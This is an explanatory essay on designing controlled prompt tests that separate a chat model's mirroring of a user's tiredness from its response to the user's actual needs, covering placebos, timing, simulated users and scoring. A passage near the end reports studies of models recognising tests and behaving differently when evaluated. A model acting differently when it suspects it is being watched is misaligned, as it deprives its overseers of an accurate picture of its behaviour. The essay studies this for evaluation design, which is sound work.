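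When the cheerful driver who hasn't slept asks how to spell a word, a model that follows mood will answer, match the excitement and perhaps wish the user a good trip. A model that follows need will also spell the word, but it will point out that driving after a night without sleep is dangerous. It can give this warning in a cheerful tone.

Either model should give only the spelling to the cheerful driver who slept well. The test should still include this user, because some models may warn anyone who mentions driving. Without the rested driver for comparison, such a warning would look like a response to the sleepless night.

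A mirroring model and a concerned model will probably both advise the exhausted driver to rest, the first because the user sounds worn out and the second because driving tired is dangerous. We can't tell which motive is behind the advice from the advice alone, though "you deserve a break" would suggest mirroring more than "please don't drive yet" would.

The two kinds of model also respond differently to the exhausted user who is going to bed. A model that follows the user's mood may groan along or tell the user to get some sleep. A model that follows the user's need gives the spelling, perhaps with a few words of sympathy, and adds nothing else because the user has already decided to sleep. This case would reveal behaviour like Claude's badly timed advice to go to bed.

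Only the cheerful driver who hasn't slept and the exhausted user on the way to bed distinguish the two models. Conversation logs probably contain relatively few such users, which is another reason to write the prompts deliberately. Anthropic's test message about driving all night describes someone like the first user, but it asks for Claude's opinion, so the test doesn't show whether Claude would have raised the danger unprompted.

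Real models probably respond to both a user's mood and what the user needs, to some extent. A researcher could send each message many times and count how often the reply advises the user to rest or avoid driving.

| | Cheerful | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 40% | 90% |
| No particular risk | 2% | 30% |

Need raises the rate by 38 points for cheerful users and 60 for exhausted ones, an average of 49. Exhaustion raises it by 50 points when there is a risk and 28 when there isn't, an average of 39. This imaginary model responds to danger, but it fails to warn most of the cheerful drivers who need it and needlessly warns nearly a third of the people who are already going to bed.

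Even so, not all of the 39 points are a mistake. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) argues that a user's tone is an important clue to unstated risks, and a driver who feels exhausted may well be less fit to drive than one who feels fine after the same sleepless night. Tiredness is therefore harder to test than sadness, since the word "exhausted" describes a mood and is also evidence of a need. For the same reason, the two users without a particular risk differ in more than mood. An exhausted person who slept nine hours might still be unsafe to drive, so the example has to remove the drive.

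The percentages cover only advice, so a researcher would have to record tone separately. A model could sound weary with both exhausted users but warn only the two sleepless drivers, in which case its tone would match the users' mood while its advice depended on what they needed. Those warnings would count as caretaking, which can be a sign of concern or of its absence, depending on who receives it.

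Tone and advice can also interfere with each other. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) reports that mildly supportive prompts made models more caring with little loss of safety, while strongly validating prompts made them less safe and sometimes less caring too. Safety fell most for loneliness and substance use.

Nobody seems to have run the full comparison for tiredness, but results from health advice suggest that models can adapt to a user without meeting the user's needs. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rated real ChatGPT conversations from four countries, first with a fixed rubric and then in light of what the users had disclosed about themselves. One in four of the conversations that passed the fixed rubric were rated high-risk in the second round. ChatGPT had used the disclosures to personalise its tone and content but hadn't added warnings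 or referrals. The disclosures included all kinds of personal facts, so this isn't evidence about mood in particular.

### Other signs of concern

Advice based on a user's needs should also fit their situation. The sleepless driver could be advised to wait, take a train or ask someone else to drive, whereas a reminder to drink water and be kind to yourself would suit almost anyone. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) similarly defines safety by what would happen if the particular user acted on the advice. But a model can produce a fitting warning just by associating "up all night" with "drive", without weighing anything else the user has said. A reply that fits badly is ambiguous too, because the model may just be poor at inferring needs. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tested whether AI agents meet requirements that users leave unstated, the best model met all of them in only 48.3 percent of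 scenarios.

Concern also shows in how a model responds when the user declines its advice. If someone answers "I know, I'm fine, just the spelling please", a model that keeps mentioning sleep is no longer responding to the user's needs. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) describes a similar failure in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. The test user was a child who had trouble sleeping and gave indirect signs of distress. Copilot kept offering reassurance and sleep advice even after the child wrote "I just want to sleep". All the models in the test treated the conversation mainly as a problem of sleep and comfort, and missed that the child might not be safe.

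However, a model may drop the subject only because it gives in to everyone. Most good friends would accept "I'm fine" from a tired person on the sofa, but would try at least once more if that person were about to drive. A useful test is therefore whether a model persists more when the danger is greater.

The user also asked for a spelling, and a concerned reply should include it. A peer counsellor in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues complained that the model kept offering advice that wasn't needed. But a model that ignores every disclosure would also give the spelling, so doing so is evidence of concern only if the same model warns the people who need it. A model also shouldn't always do as asked. If the sleepless driver asked for the fastest route home, a reply that first questioned the journey could serve them better than one that went straight to the directions.

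Another check is to remove the emotional words. Without "I feel amazing!" and "I'm exhausted", the two sleepless drivers send the same message, and a model that responds to what users need should still warn them. If the warnings disappear, they probably depended on how the user sounded.

Removing the emotion words from a message doesn't remove the emotion, though. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that even a small model, with one billion parameters, could detect with near-perfect reliability when a message without emotion words was emotionally significant. "I've been up all night" already suggests tiredness, so a warning that remains after the edit could still be a response to an implied mood. The edit can also remove useful facts. If a user deletes "I'm scared" from a message about their partner, a reply that expresses less worry isn't necessarily worse.

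### What would passing the test show?

A model that passed would warn both sleepless drivers at about the same rate, would not warn the other two users, and would do the same when the wording changed. That would be good evidence that its advice depends on this need, and it would rule out the idea that it only reacts to gloomy language.

Responding to a user's tiredness wouldn't be evidence that the model cares in the sense of feeling something. Montemayor and colleagues point out that psychopathic patients can recognise other people's emotions very well yet feel no remorse. A con artist can study people's needs closely, and an insurer can predict which drivers will crash, without caring about any of them. A company that fears lawsuits might train its model to warn tired drivers, and the warnings could be identical to those of a model trained to protect users.

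Mirroring would not count against concern either, since a caring person can groan along with a tired friend and still stop them from driving. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared human peer counsellors with a chat model. The human counsellors answered clients with remarks like "ooof" and "Oh wow...3 years", which one of the psychologists who reviewed the sessions said can make a client feel heard. The counsellors were also better than the model at telling which disclosures mattered, while the model tended to treat them all as equally important.

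A model that passes the test for one need might still fail for another. It could have learned about tired drivers from many safety leaflets and still miss a child's hint that home isn't safe. Detecting a need and responding well to it are also partly separate skills. In the English tests by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5 judged the severity of crises correctly 64 percent of the time and Kimi K2 52 percent, but Kimi K2 ranked first of nine models in emotional conversation and GPT-5 ranked eighth.

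The result might not hold in voice mode either. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) notes that models say much less when they speak than when they write, so a spoken reply may be too short to acknowledge the feeling, name the risk and tell the user what to do. A reply that kept the sympathy and dropped the warning would sound just as caring to the sleepless driver but help them less.

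## How is a controlled prompt test built?

A controlled test sends a model the same request many times and changes only what the user discloses. Nobody seems to have published one that separates the effect of tiredness from that of the time of day, but experiments on mood and recent work on testing methods provide most of what is needed to build one. Anyone with access to a model's API could run it.

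The test starts with twenty or thirty ordinary requests with no emotional content, such as fixing a formula, halving a recipe or explaining how a fixed-rate mortgage works. The set should exclude requests about driving or medication, because the user's tiredness could change the right answer. It should also exclude creative writing, because a model may put the user's mood into the story instead of the conversation. Some requests should leave room for a little chat, since a model that only has to spell a word has few chances to show tone.

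The researcher then adds one sentence to each request and leaves the rest unchanged, including the punctuation. This makes a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the feature under test. Exact copying matters because Zhao and colleagues found that rewording a maths question affected accuracy far more than adding a mood did.

### Seven versions of one request

The request might be "Can you fix this formula?", followed by a spreadsheet sum with a missing bracket. Each version, or arm, of the test adds a different sentence to it.

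| Arm | Added sentence | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | None | | |
| Placebo | "I'm on a train." | No disclosure | The effect of any personal remark |
| Tired | "I'm exhausted." | Placebo | The effect of the user's tiredness |
| Sad | "I'm feeling really low." | Placebo | The effect of sadness |
| Cheerful | "I'm in a great mood." | Placebo | The effect of cheerfulness |
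| Clock time only | "It's 2 a.m." | Placebo | The effect of the hour, or of mentioning a time at all |
| Third person | "My colleague is exhausted." | Tired | Whether it matters who is tired |

Comparing the sad and cheerful arms also gives a rough mirroring slope for valence, once people have rated how pleasant each sentence sounds. Comparing the tired and sad arms shows whether the model treats tiredness as a separate state. If both users get the same stock sympathy and neither reply mentions rest, the model may just be responding to something unpleasant.

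The prompt about an exhausted colleague tests whether the model reacts to the word "exhausted" regardless of whom it describes. If the model tells the user to get some sleep, it has reacted to the word alone. Advice that the colleague should rest needs a separate count, because it is about the right person. Strictly speaking, this prompt also needs its own placebo, such as "My colleague is on a train", because mentioning a second person could change the reply by itself. A further check is "I'm not exhausted at all", which contains the word but denies the state.

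The added sentence should be about the user's life, not the task or the model. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write sentences expressing the user's feeling towards the assistant solving the problem, and one angry sentence dismissed the question as nonsense. A model that answers such a message stiffly may be responding to the criticism rather than the user's mood. "This formula is exhausting" has the same problem, because it describes the task as well as the user.

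### What a placebo can catch

The closest precedent for the placebo comes from *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026), which tested the disclosure of a mental health condition rather than mood or tiredness. Yildirim gave models 176 multi-step tasks that required tools, in harmful and harmless versions. Some prompts contained only the task. Others began with a bland biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel. A third set added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to the biography.

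These are the shares of harmless tasks that three Claude models refused.

| Model | Task only | With biography | With biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

If Yildirim had left out the bland biography, the disclosure would have seemed to raise Opus's refusals by 18 points. More than half of that rise came from the biography's details about reading, films and travel. The disclosure's additional effect was usually modest, and across the whole study it often wasn't statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

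The biography is an imperfect placebo because the version with the disclosure is one sentence longer. Yildirim partly addressed this by replacing the mental health condition with a physical disability or a chronic illness in tests of three models. Those sentences didn't consistently have the same effect, so the extra length probably doesn't fully explain the result. But Yildirim notes that the words "mental health" could have triggered a safety filter, or that the biography could have drawn attention away from the instructions. A study of tiredness would have the same uncertainty if it used only one sentence per arm.

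No placebo is completely neutral. "I'm on a train" may imply that the user is reading on a phone with a poor connection and wants a short answer. "I've just moved house" suggests stress, and "I'm wearing green socks" is so irrelevant that it may prompt an odd reply. Using four or five placebos and checking whether they produce similar replies is therefore safer. The researcher can drop any that stands out, ideally in a pilot before seeing any results for the tired arm.

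### Tired or not, at 2 a.m. or 10 a.m.

The seven arms can't show how tiredness and the hour work together. For that, the researcher crosses them, so that each hour appears both with and without tiredness. "I'm on a train" makes a poor placebo here, since a person on a train at 2 a.m. is probably having a long night. "I'm at my sister's" is plausible at either hour, which gives these four messages:

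- "It's 10 a.m. and I'm at my sister's."
- "It's 10 a.m. and I'm exhausted."
- "It's 2 a.m. and I'm at my sister's."
- "It's 2 a.m. and I'm exhausted."

The table below uses invented figures for the share of replies that advise the user to rest. Each row is a different imaginary model.

| What the model responds to | 10 a.m., sister's | 10 a.m., exhausted | 2 a.m., sister's | 2 a.m., exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
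| The word "exhausted" | 2% | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| The hour | 2% | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| Each separately | 2% | 32% | 22% | 52% |
| Only the two together | 2% | 4% | 4% | 60% |
| Neither (a general habit) | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

We can tell the third and fourth models apart by comparing the effect of exhaustion at the two hours. For the third model, exhaustion adds 30 points at both 10 a.m. and 2 a.m., so the hour doesn't change its effect. For the fourth, it adds 2 points at 10 a.m. and 56 at 2 a.m. This 54-point difference is called an interaction, and here it means that the model rarely gives the advice unless it has both clues.

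Real results will be harder to interpret. A model that advises rest in 95 percent of cases can increase that rate by only 5 points, so a small interaction near the top or bottom of the scale may not mean much. The figures also depend on what counts as advice to rest. A sensible model might tell the exhausted user to go to bed at 2 a.m. but to take a break or have an early night at 10 a.m. If all this advice were counted in one category, that model would look like the one in the first row, which ignores the hour. The researcher should therefore record advice to go to bed now separately from advice to take a break or have an early night. "Good night" at 10 a.m. should also have its own category, given the complaints about Claude.

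A rise in the first row's pattern doesn't prove that the model reacts only to a word, since it may well be inferring that the user is tired. The exhausted colleague and "I'm not exhausted at all" help distinguish these explanations because they use the word without saying that the user is tired. Advice to the user at the sister's house at 2 a.m. could mean that the model infers tiredness from the hour, or that it has a rule about being up late. Adding "It's 2 a.m. and I'm wide awake" would help here, because if the advice disappears, the model was probably inferring tiredness.

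The same four messages can also measure tone, which may show a different pattern. A model could sound subdued whenever the user says they are exhausted, but mention bed only at night. The mirroring would then depend on the disclosure alone, and the caretaking on both the disclosure and the hour.

### Why two hours aren't enough

A difference between 2 a.m. and 10 a.m. may have nothing to do with night, just as the two dates in Rob Lynch's test couldn't show that December was special. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the same questions with randomness turned off, putting each date in 2024 in the system prompt in turn. Although the dates were irrelevant to the questions, accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on maths problems.

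Those figures exaggerate the difference a researcher would see between two dates, since they compare the highest and lowest scores from a whole year. For Llama 3.1 8B on one general-knowledge test, the typical variation was under 1 percent of the average score. Six different wordings of the system prompt produced about the same variation. No date was consistently good or bad across models. A date that raised one model's score above its average did the same for another model only 51 percent of the time, as we would expect from chance.

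Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested dates and correct answers rather than hours and tone, but small changes to a prompt could easily affect tone just as unpredictably. To guard against this, a test can use several hours from each part of the day, such as 1:10, 2:00 and 3:40 a.m. for night and 10:00 a.m., 11:20 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. for day, and write them in more than one format. An effect of night should appear in most of the night hours tested. If it appears at 2:00 but not at 1:10 or 3:40, it is probably noise.

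### Several wordings and several strengths

Each disclosure also needs several wordings. "I'm exhausted", "I'm so tired" and "I can barely keep my eyes open" should have roughly the same effect if the model responds to their meaning. Researchers disagree about how much wording matters in general. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that models' answers to subjective questions change more with the prompt than their answers to factual ones. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), which tested seven models with twelve prompt templates, argues that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring that marks correct answers wrong because of their phrasing. But a mirroring test measures the phrasing itself, so better scoring can't remove all of the variation. The researcher has to average the results over several wordings and report how much the results differ between them.

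Some of the wordings should avoid words for tiredness. *Whether, Not Which* offers a model. Its author, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that conveyed an emotion only through events and behaviour, plus 96 neutral scenes on the same topics. A simple search for emotional keywords found none in the great majority of the emotional scenes. For tiredness, a similar pair would be "I've been up since yesterday morning" and "I've been in Leeds since yesterday morning". They share almost every word, but only the first suggests a lack of sleep.

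To estimate a slope, the researcher needs prompts that express each state at several strengths. Zhao and colleagues used "I am sad", "I am very sad" and "I am extremely sad", which are repetitive but easy to control. More natural sentences tend to change in other ways as they get stronger. For example, Patel and colleagues give two versions of the same angry complaint, and the stronger one puts whole phrases in capital letters. If the reply to it contains more exclamation marks, the model may be copying the typing style as well as the anger. Prompts for tiredness could go from "I'm a bit tired" to "I'm tired" to "I'm completely exhausted", all with normal capitalization.

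Human raters should score all the sentences for valence, arousal and tiredness before they are given to any model, because writers have different ideas of what a sad sentence is. For one medical question in the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote that the user was "utterly heartbroken", while a graduate student wrote that the user was concerned about the patient. Without ratings, a model that responded more to the first sentence would seem to be sensitive to who wrote it.

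The position of the mood sentence probably matters less, at least for accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues moved the mood wording from the start of a maths problem to the middle or the end, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for every model and emotion. Position may affect tone more, because a disclosure at the end is the last thing the model reads before it replies. The simplest solution is to keep the sentence at one end of the prompt for the main test and try the other end with a few requests.

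### Putting the time in the system prompt

A user who writes "It's 2 a.m." has chosen to mention the time and may be hoping for sympathy. Putting "Current time: 02:00" in the system prompt gives the model the same information without the user bringing it up. Running the test both ways shows whether the model responds to the hour itself or to the user's remark about it. The system prompt should be identical in every arm except for the time, which is changed to a daytime hour for comparison.

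A researcher could also test conflicting times by putting 10:00 in the system prompt and having the user say it's 2 a.m. This is roughly what would happen if an app supplied the time in the wrong time zone. A model that suggested going to bed would be relying on the user, who is more likely to know the correct time.

A model may still receive the date when the system prompt is left empty. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent GPT-5.1 questions through the API without a system prompt, OpenAI's servers added the date anyway. The model's accuracy varied by up to 4 points over a week in December 2025, although repeats on the same date gave identical scores. The researchers couldn't set the date themselves, so something else on the servers might also have changed from day to day. They recommend removing the date where possible, or otherwise fixing and reporting it.

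When researchers outside the company can't remove a hidden date, they can still keep it from biasing the comparison by running all the arms on the same days, in random order. If the tired messages went out on Monday and the placebos on Tuesday, a difference between them could come from the date.

### Adding a long conversation

Many complaints about Claude's bedtime advice came from long sessions, which a single message can't reproduce. The researcher can put neutral exchanges before the final request, with the same number in every arm, as Shin and colleagues did in their study of risky plans. The researcher might repeat the test with zero, ten and forty earlier messages, all about spreadsheets and recipes. If advice to rest becomes more common as the history grows, the length of the conversation is enough to produce it.

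Conversation length and elapsed time are easy to confuse, because forty messages usually take longer than ten. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) separates them by attaching times to the messages and comparing conversations of different lengths that lasted about the same time, either a few minutes or a few days. To test bedtime advice, a researcher could spread the same forty messages over five hours or three weeks. A model that uses the timestamps might suggest sleep only in the five-hour version, while a model that relies on length alone would respond the same way to both.

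A model must calculate the time between messages from their timestamps, so it may miss a gap that it would account for if given in words. The same study therefore also stated the elapsed time directly. If a model stops telling people to go to bed once it is told that seven hours have passed since the last message, its earlier mistakes probably came from not calculating the gap.

If the model writes new replies in each arm, the conversations will diverge before the final request. It is better to save one neutral conversation with the model under test and reuse it in every arm, adding the disclosure only in the last message. A further version could put the disclosure at the beginning to test whether a model still brings it up forty messages later.

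### Clean sessions and complete records

Every trial should start in a new session with memory and access to past chats turned off. Otherwise the model might store "User is exhausted" in one trial and offer sympathy in the next, where the user is supposed to be on a train. This would make the arms look more alike than they are. Memory can also change people's behaviour. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people whose assistant had a memory shared more opinions and personal experiences than a control group. This can't affect scripted messages, but it would complicate any comparison with ordinary users.

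Chat models usually reply differently each time they get the same message, so the researcher has to send each message repeatedly. The more the replies vary, the more repeats are needed. Setting the temperature, which controls this variation, to zero would make the replies more consistent, but the researcher would then see only one of the many replies that users might get.

The output limit should be generous. Shin and colleagues first capped replies at 700 tokens, which cut off four models mid-sentence. In a test of caretaking, that would be a serious problem, because the lines the researcher wants to count, such as "now get some sleep", tend to come at the end of a reply.

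The records should include the exact model version, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the output limit, the full system prompt, and the date and hour of each trial. A name such as "the latest Claude" isn't enough, since the company can change which model it refers to. If the provider offers a dated version, such as the gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used, using it gives other people a better chance of repeating the test.

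The API gives the most control, but most people use an app with its own long system prompt. Even one line in a prompt can make a large difference, as Zhang and Zhong found when they told a small model that it was very emotional. A smaller version of the test should therefore run in the app, with a new account and the same messages. The researcher can't set the app's clock, so it makes sense to send the 2 a.m. messages at 2 a.m. and the morning ones in the morning.

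### A tired user may want a shorter answer

If an assistant gives exhausted users short, plain replies with no jokes or exclamation marks, it may be mirroring their tiredness. It could also be giving them good service, since a tired person may not want to read a long answer and mentioning tiredness works as a polite request for a short one.

An extra arm, in which the user writes "Keep it short, please" without mentioning tiredness, can help separate changes in tone from changes in length. If the replies have the same tone as those to the exhausted user, brevity may be the only effect to explain. If the replies to the exhausted user are wearier or gentler at the same length, brevity doesn't account for the difference. The researcher could also add "Answer in two sentences" to every arm. This removes most of the difference in length but leaves the model less room for sympathy or advice, so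 it shouldn't replace the main test.

A shorter answer is a real effect of mentioning tiredness, and perhaps the most useful one, so it would be wrong to remove it as an error. But it isn't evidence that the model has taken on the user's mood.

### Will the model notice that it's a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of the tests were in chat form, and many were short questions, much like the prompts in a minimal pair.

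This result is closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what happens in practice, because the researchers asked the models outright whether they were being tested. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted while fixing a formula. The study also didn't examine whether suspecting a test changes how a model treats tired users.

A model can still suspect a test after being told that the user is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models put the chance of a test at 15 to 55 percent even when the system prompt described a real deployment. Their estimates were similar or higher when the system prompt was empty. Models seem to recognize tests from the wording of the messages. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the clues include stiff, formal questions, multiple-choice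 formats and items that the model remembers from well-known tests. A researcher can avoid these clues by adapting requests from public collections of real chats and keeping their typos and lower case.

Artificial-looking messages are a bigger problem if one arm looks more artificial than another. If all the messages look equally artificial, we can still learn something by comparing the replies, although a model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test may react less to every message. But the placebo "I'm on a train. Can you fix this formula?" may look stranger than the same request with "I'm exhausted", because people more often mention tiredness when they ask for help. The difference in the replies could then be partly due to the odd placebo.

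A researcher can use the questions in *EvalDetectBench* to check whether the messages look like tests. One asks whether the interaction seems to have emerged naturally, for example through informal phrasing. After the main test, the researcher can show the transcripts to the same model in new sessions, ask several of these questions and compare the answers across arms. Using several matters because a question that works well with one model can be almost useless with another. The placebo messages need rewriting if they look much more like tests than the tired ones.

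### From scripts to real users

Scripted messages can't change in response to what the model says. A real user might answer "go to bed" with a joke, an argument or a thank-you, and the model's next reply would depend on that answer. Having another language model play the user would allow longer conversations, but simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real ones.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer service tasks. About 29 percent of the people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, while the people were polite in 15 percent of theirs. The simulated users also expressed less frustration and gave more information at once. On an overall scale of similarity to people, the best simulator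 scored 76 out of 100, while people compared with one another scored about 93.

The people in that study were acting out assigned roles, so even their frustration may have been milder than a real customer's. The gap between simulated and real users could be larger for tiredness. A simulated user may claim to be exhausted and then write three tidy, courteous sentences, so the model under test would see the claim without the short messages, missing words and impatience that might come with it. Better instructions don't necessarily help. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some features improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small trial.

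The choice of simulator can also affect the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that simulators based on detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people. That may be true for judging whether an assistant completes a task, but the case is weaker for a study of mood, because the way a tired person writes is part of what the model responds to.

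Scripts are therefore better for the main test, while simulated users can help explore how longer conversations might develop. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller selection of the tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. To study tiredness, researchers could ask volunteers to bring their own requests to the assistant in the morning and late at night. Researchers can't randomise how tired the volunteers are, but they could toss a coin to decide whether volunteers mention it. If the assistant treats those who don't mention it differently when they are tired, it may be inferring tiredness from how they write, although people may also ask for different things late at night.

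## How are the replies scored and analysed?

If the exhausted user gets the reply "Ugh, long night. Add a bracket after B12, then get some sleep!", the model has echoed the user's tiredness, given unrequested advice and fixed the formula. A single "empathy" score would not distinguish these behaviours, and it might not match people's judgment. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), an LLM judge's overall empathy scores only weakly predicted which of two conversations people found more empathic.

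Seven outcomes are better recorded separately. Valence and arousal are scored on a scale. Acknowledgement, caretaking and claims by the model to share the user's state are each scored yes or no. The other two are the reply's length and whether it completes the task correctly.

Researchers use four main tools to score the outcomes that involve emotion: trained classifiers, LLM judges, human raters and word lists that give each word a fixed rating.

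| Outcome | Word list | Trained classifier | LLM judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Rough | Fair if the reply names an emotion | Good | Good on average |
| Arousal | Poor | Poor for low-energy states | Weak for single replies, better on average | Often disagree |
| Acknowledgement | Finds only stock phrases | Needs special training | Good with a clear definition | Needed to check the judge |
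| Caretaking | Confuses "get some rest" with "the rest of the column" | Needs special training | Good | Needed to check the judge |
| Claim to share the state | Finds "I'm tired too" but misses rewordings | Needs special training | Probably good | Should check every case |

A program can measure a reply's length by counting its words. Lv and colleagues also counted bullet points, stock openers such as "I understand how you feel" and stock closers such as "I'm here to listen". These counts are easy to compute and show whether a longer reply contains more help or more padding.

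The best way to check whether a reply is correct depends on the request. A researcher can run a repaired formula or compare a halved recipe with the right amounts. To check an explanation of a mortgage, the researcher needs a list of facts it should contain.

### Valence is easier to score than arousal

The NRC-VAD Lexicon contains people's ratings of 44,728 English words. To score a reply, a program averages the ratings of its words. This works better for valence than for arousal because, as *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) points out, a word's intensity depends on its context. Averaging also dilutes any change in tone, since most of the words in a reply about a spreadsheet, for example, describe the spreadsheet.

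Some tools turn their scores into labels, which discards useful detail. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) counted a text as positive if it scored at least 0.05 on VADER, a popular tool based on a word list. If the score of a model's replies dropped from 0.60 to 0.10 when the user was sad, the replies would count as positive in both cases, and the results would not show the mirroring.

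Trained classifiers take context into account, but they can detect only the emotions labelled in their training data. The classifier that Chu and colleagues used for companion bots was trained on GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels plus "neutral". None of the labels means "tired", so the classifier would have to label a weary reply as sad, disappointed or neutral. *AI with Emotions* (2025) suggests that the collection has few labels for low-energy states because sleepy people are less likely to post.

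Valence alone can't separate tiredness from sadness. The scale in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) gives both "sluggish, tired" and "very sad" the lowest possible valence, and only their arousal differs. A study of tiredness therefore depends on measuring arousal, which is harder than measuring valence.

In *REGARD*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for their views on 500 people, places, events and other subjects connected with post-Soviet countries. Two LLM judges scored the answers, which were in Russian, and human raters scored 300 of them. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared four models' ratings of English sentences with people's ratings. The figures below are correlations, where 1 means a perfect match.

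| Comparison | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| One LLM judge with the other (Chetvergov and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Average of two judges with average of three people (Chetvergov and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Single models with average of several people (Inoshita and colleagues) | 0.49 to 0.67 | 0.19 to 0.34 |

The correlations in the last row may be lower because Inoshita and colleagues deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. The models in their study were also small, and each rated the sentences alone. Chat replies are probably closer to the answers Chetvergov and colleagues used, but those answers were opinions about monuments, and a judge that rates them well may still do badly on replies about spreadsheets.

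Human raters also disagree about arousal, which partly explains the judges' low figures on it. In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, agreement between human raters was 0.53 for valence and only 0.28 for arousal, on a measure where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Averages are more reliable than single scores. The two judges often disagreed about the arousal of a single answer, but they ranked the 19 models by average arousal in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar improvement from averaging ratings of traits such as deference and guardedness over many replies. Since a mirroring test compares averages across arms, weak agreement on single replies doesn't invalidate the test.

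Averaging removes only random errors, though. Chetvergov and colleagues describe a case where the judges rated a text's arousal at 0.50 and people rated it at 0.25, apparently because the text contained phrases like "enormous contribution". If a model often tells tired users that their day sounds "absolutely exhausting", a judge might overrate arousal in the tired arm only, and collecting more replies would then make the wrong result look more certain.

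Inoshita and colleagues also found that models agreed with people far more about emotions stated openly in the text, such as gratitude, than about emotions readers must infer, such as approval. A judge is therefore more likely to miss weariness in a flat, clipped reply than in one that begins with "ugh".

### Advice is easy to spot

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a group of crowdworkers and an LLM rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 scales, although each scale applied to only some of the conversations. Several of the scales are close to the outcomes needed here. The table shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly.

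| Scale | Experts with each other (median) | LLM with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Validating the other person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Dismissing the other person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Unrequested advice includes caretaking, and "I'm tired too" would count as shifting the focus to oneself. On both scales, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The experts found it harder to agree on whether a reply validated someone's emotions, perhaps because validating emotions is broader than acknowledging them. A narrower question, such as "Does the reply mention how the user feels?", should be easier to answer.

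Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the experts' median rating, which is less erratic than any one expert's, so its 0.63 for validation doesn't mean that it outperformed the experts. *What Users Cannot See* gives the same warning about its own judges, which it compared with the average of two experts.

People also wrote all the supportive messages in the study by Kumar and colleagues, so the result might not carry over to chat models' replies. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is somewhat reassuring, because its LLM judge agreed with human raters on whether a chatbot had raised a given point more often than the human raters agreed with each other (79.0 versus 72.9 percent of the time).

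Percentages like these can mislead when the behaviour is rare. If only 3 percent of replies advise rest, a judge that always answers "no" will be right 97 percent of the time while missing every reply that does. The researcher should report how many of the real cases the judge found and how many of its "yes" answers were correct.

A test can miss a very rare behaviour even if the judge is perfect. If 200 independent replies contain no claims of shared tiredness, the true rate of such claims could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

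To check a judge, two people could independently label about 300 replies from all the arms and models, including extra replies that the judge marked "yes". If the two people often disagree, the definition needs work before their labels can be used to assess the judge. The judge should be checked separately on each model's replies. In *EmplifAI* (2026), for example, an LLM judge's scores agreed moderately or strongly with crowdworkers' ratings for most models' dialogues, but not for an OpenAI model's.

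Another LLM can't replace these human raters. Zhang and Zhong tested how well models classified emotions in Reddit-style messages, but the "correct" labels came from a larger model, so high agreement could mean that both models make the same mistakes. Asking one LLM judge many times doesn't help much either, because its answers tend to be too similar. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) found that GPT-4o's repeated ratings of images varied less than ratings from different people.

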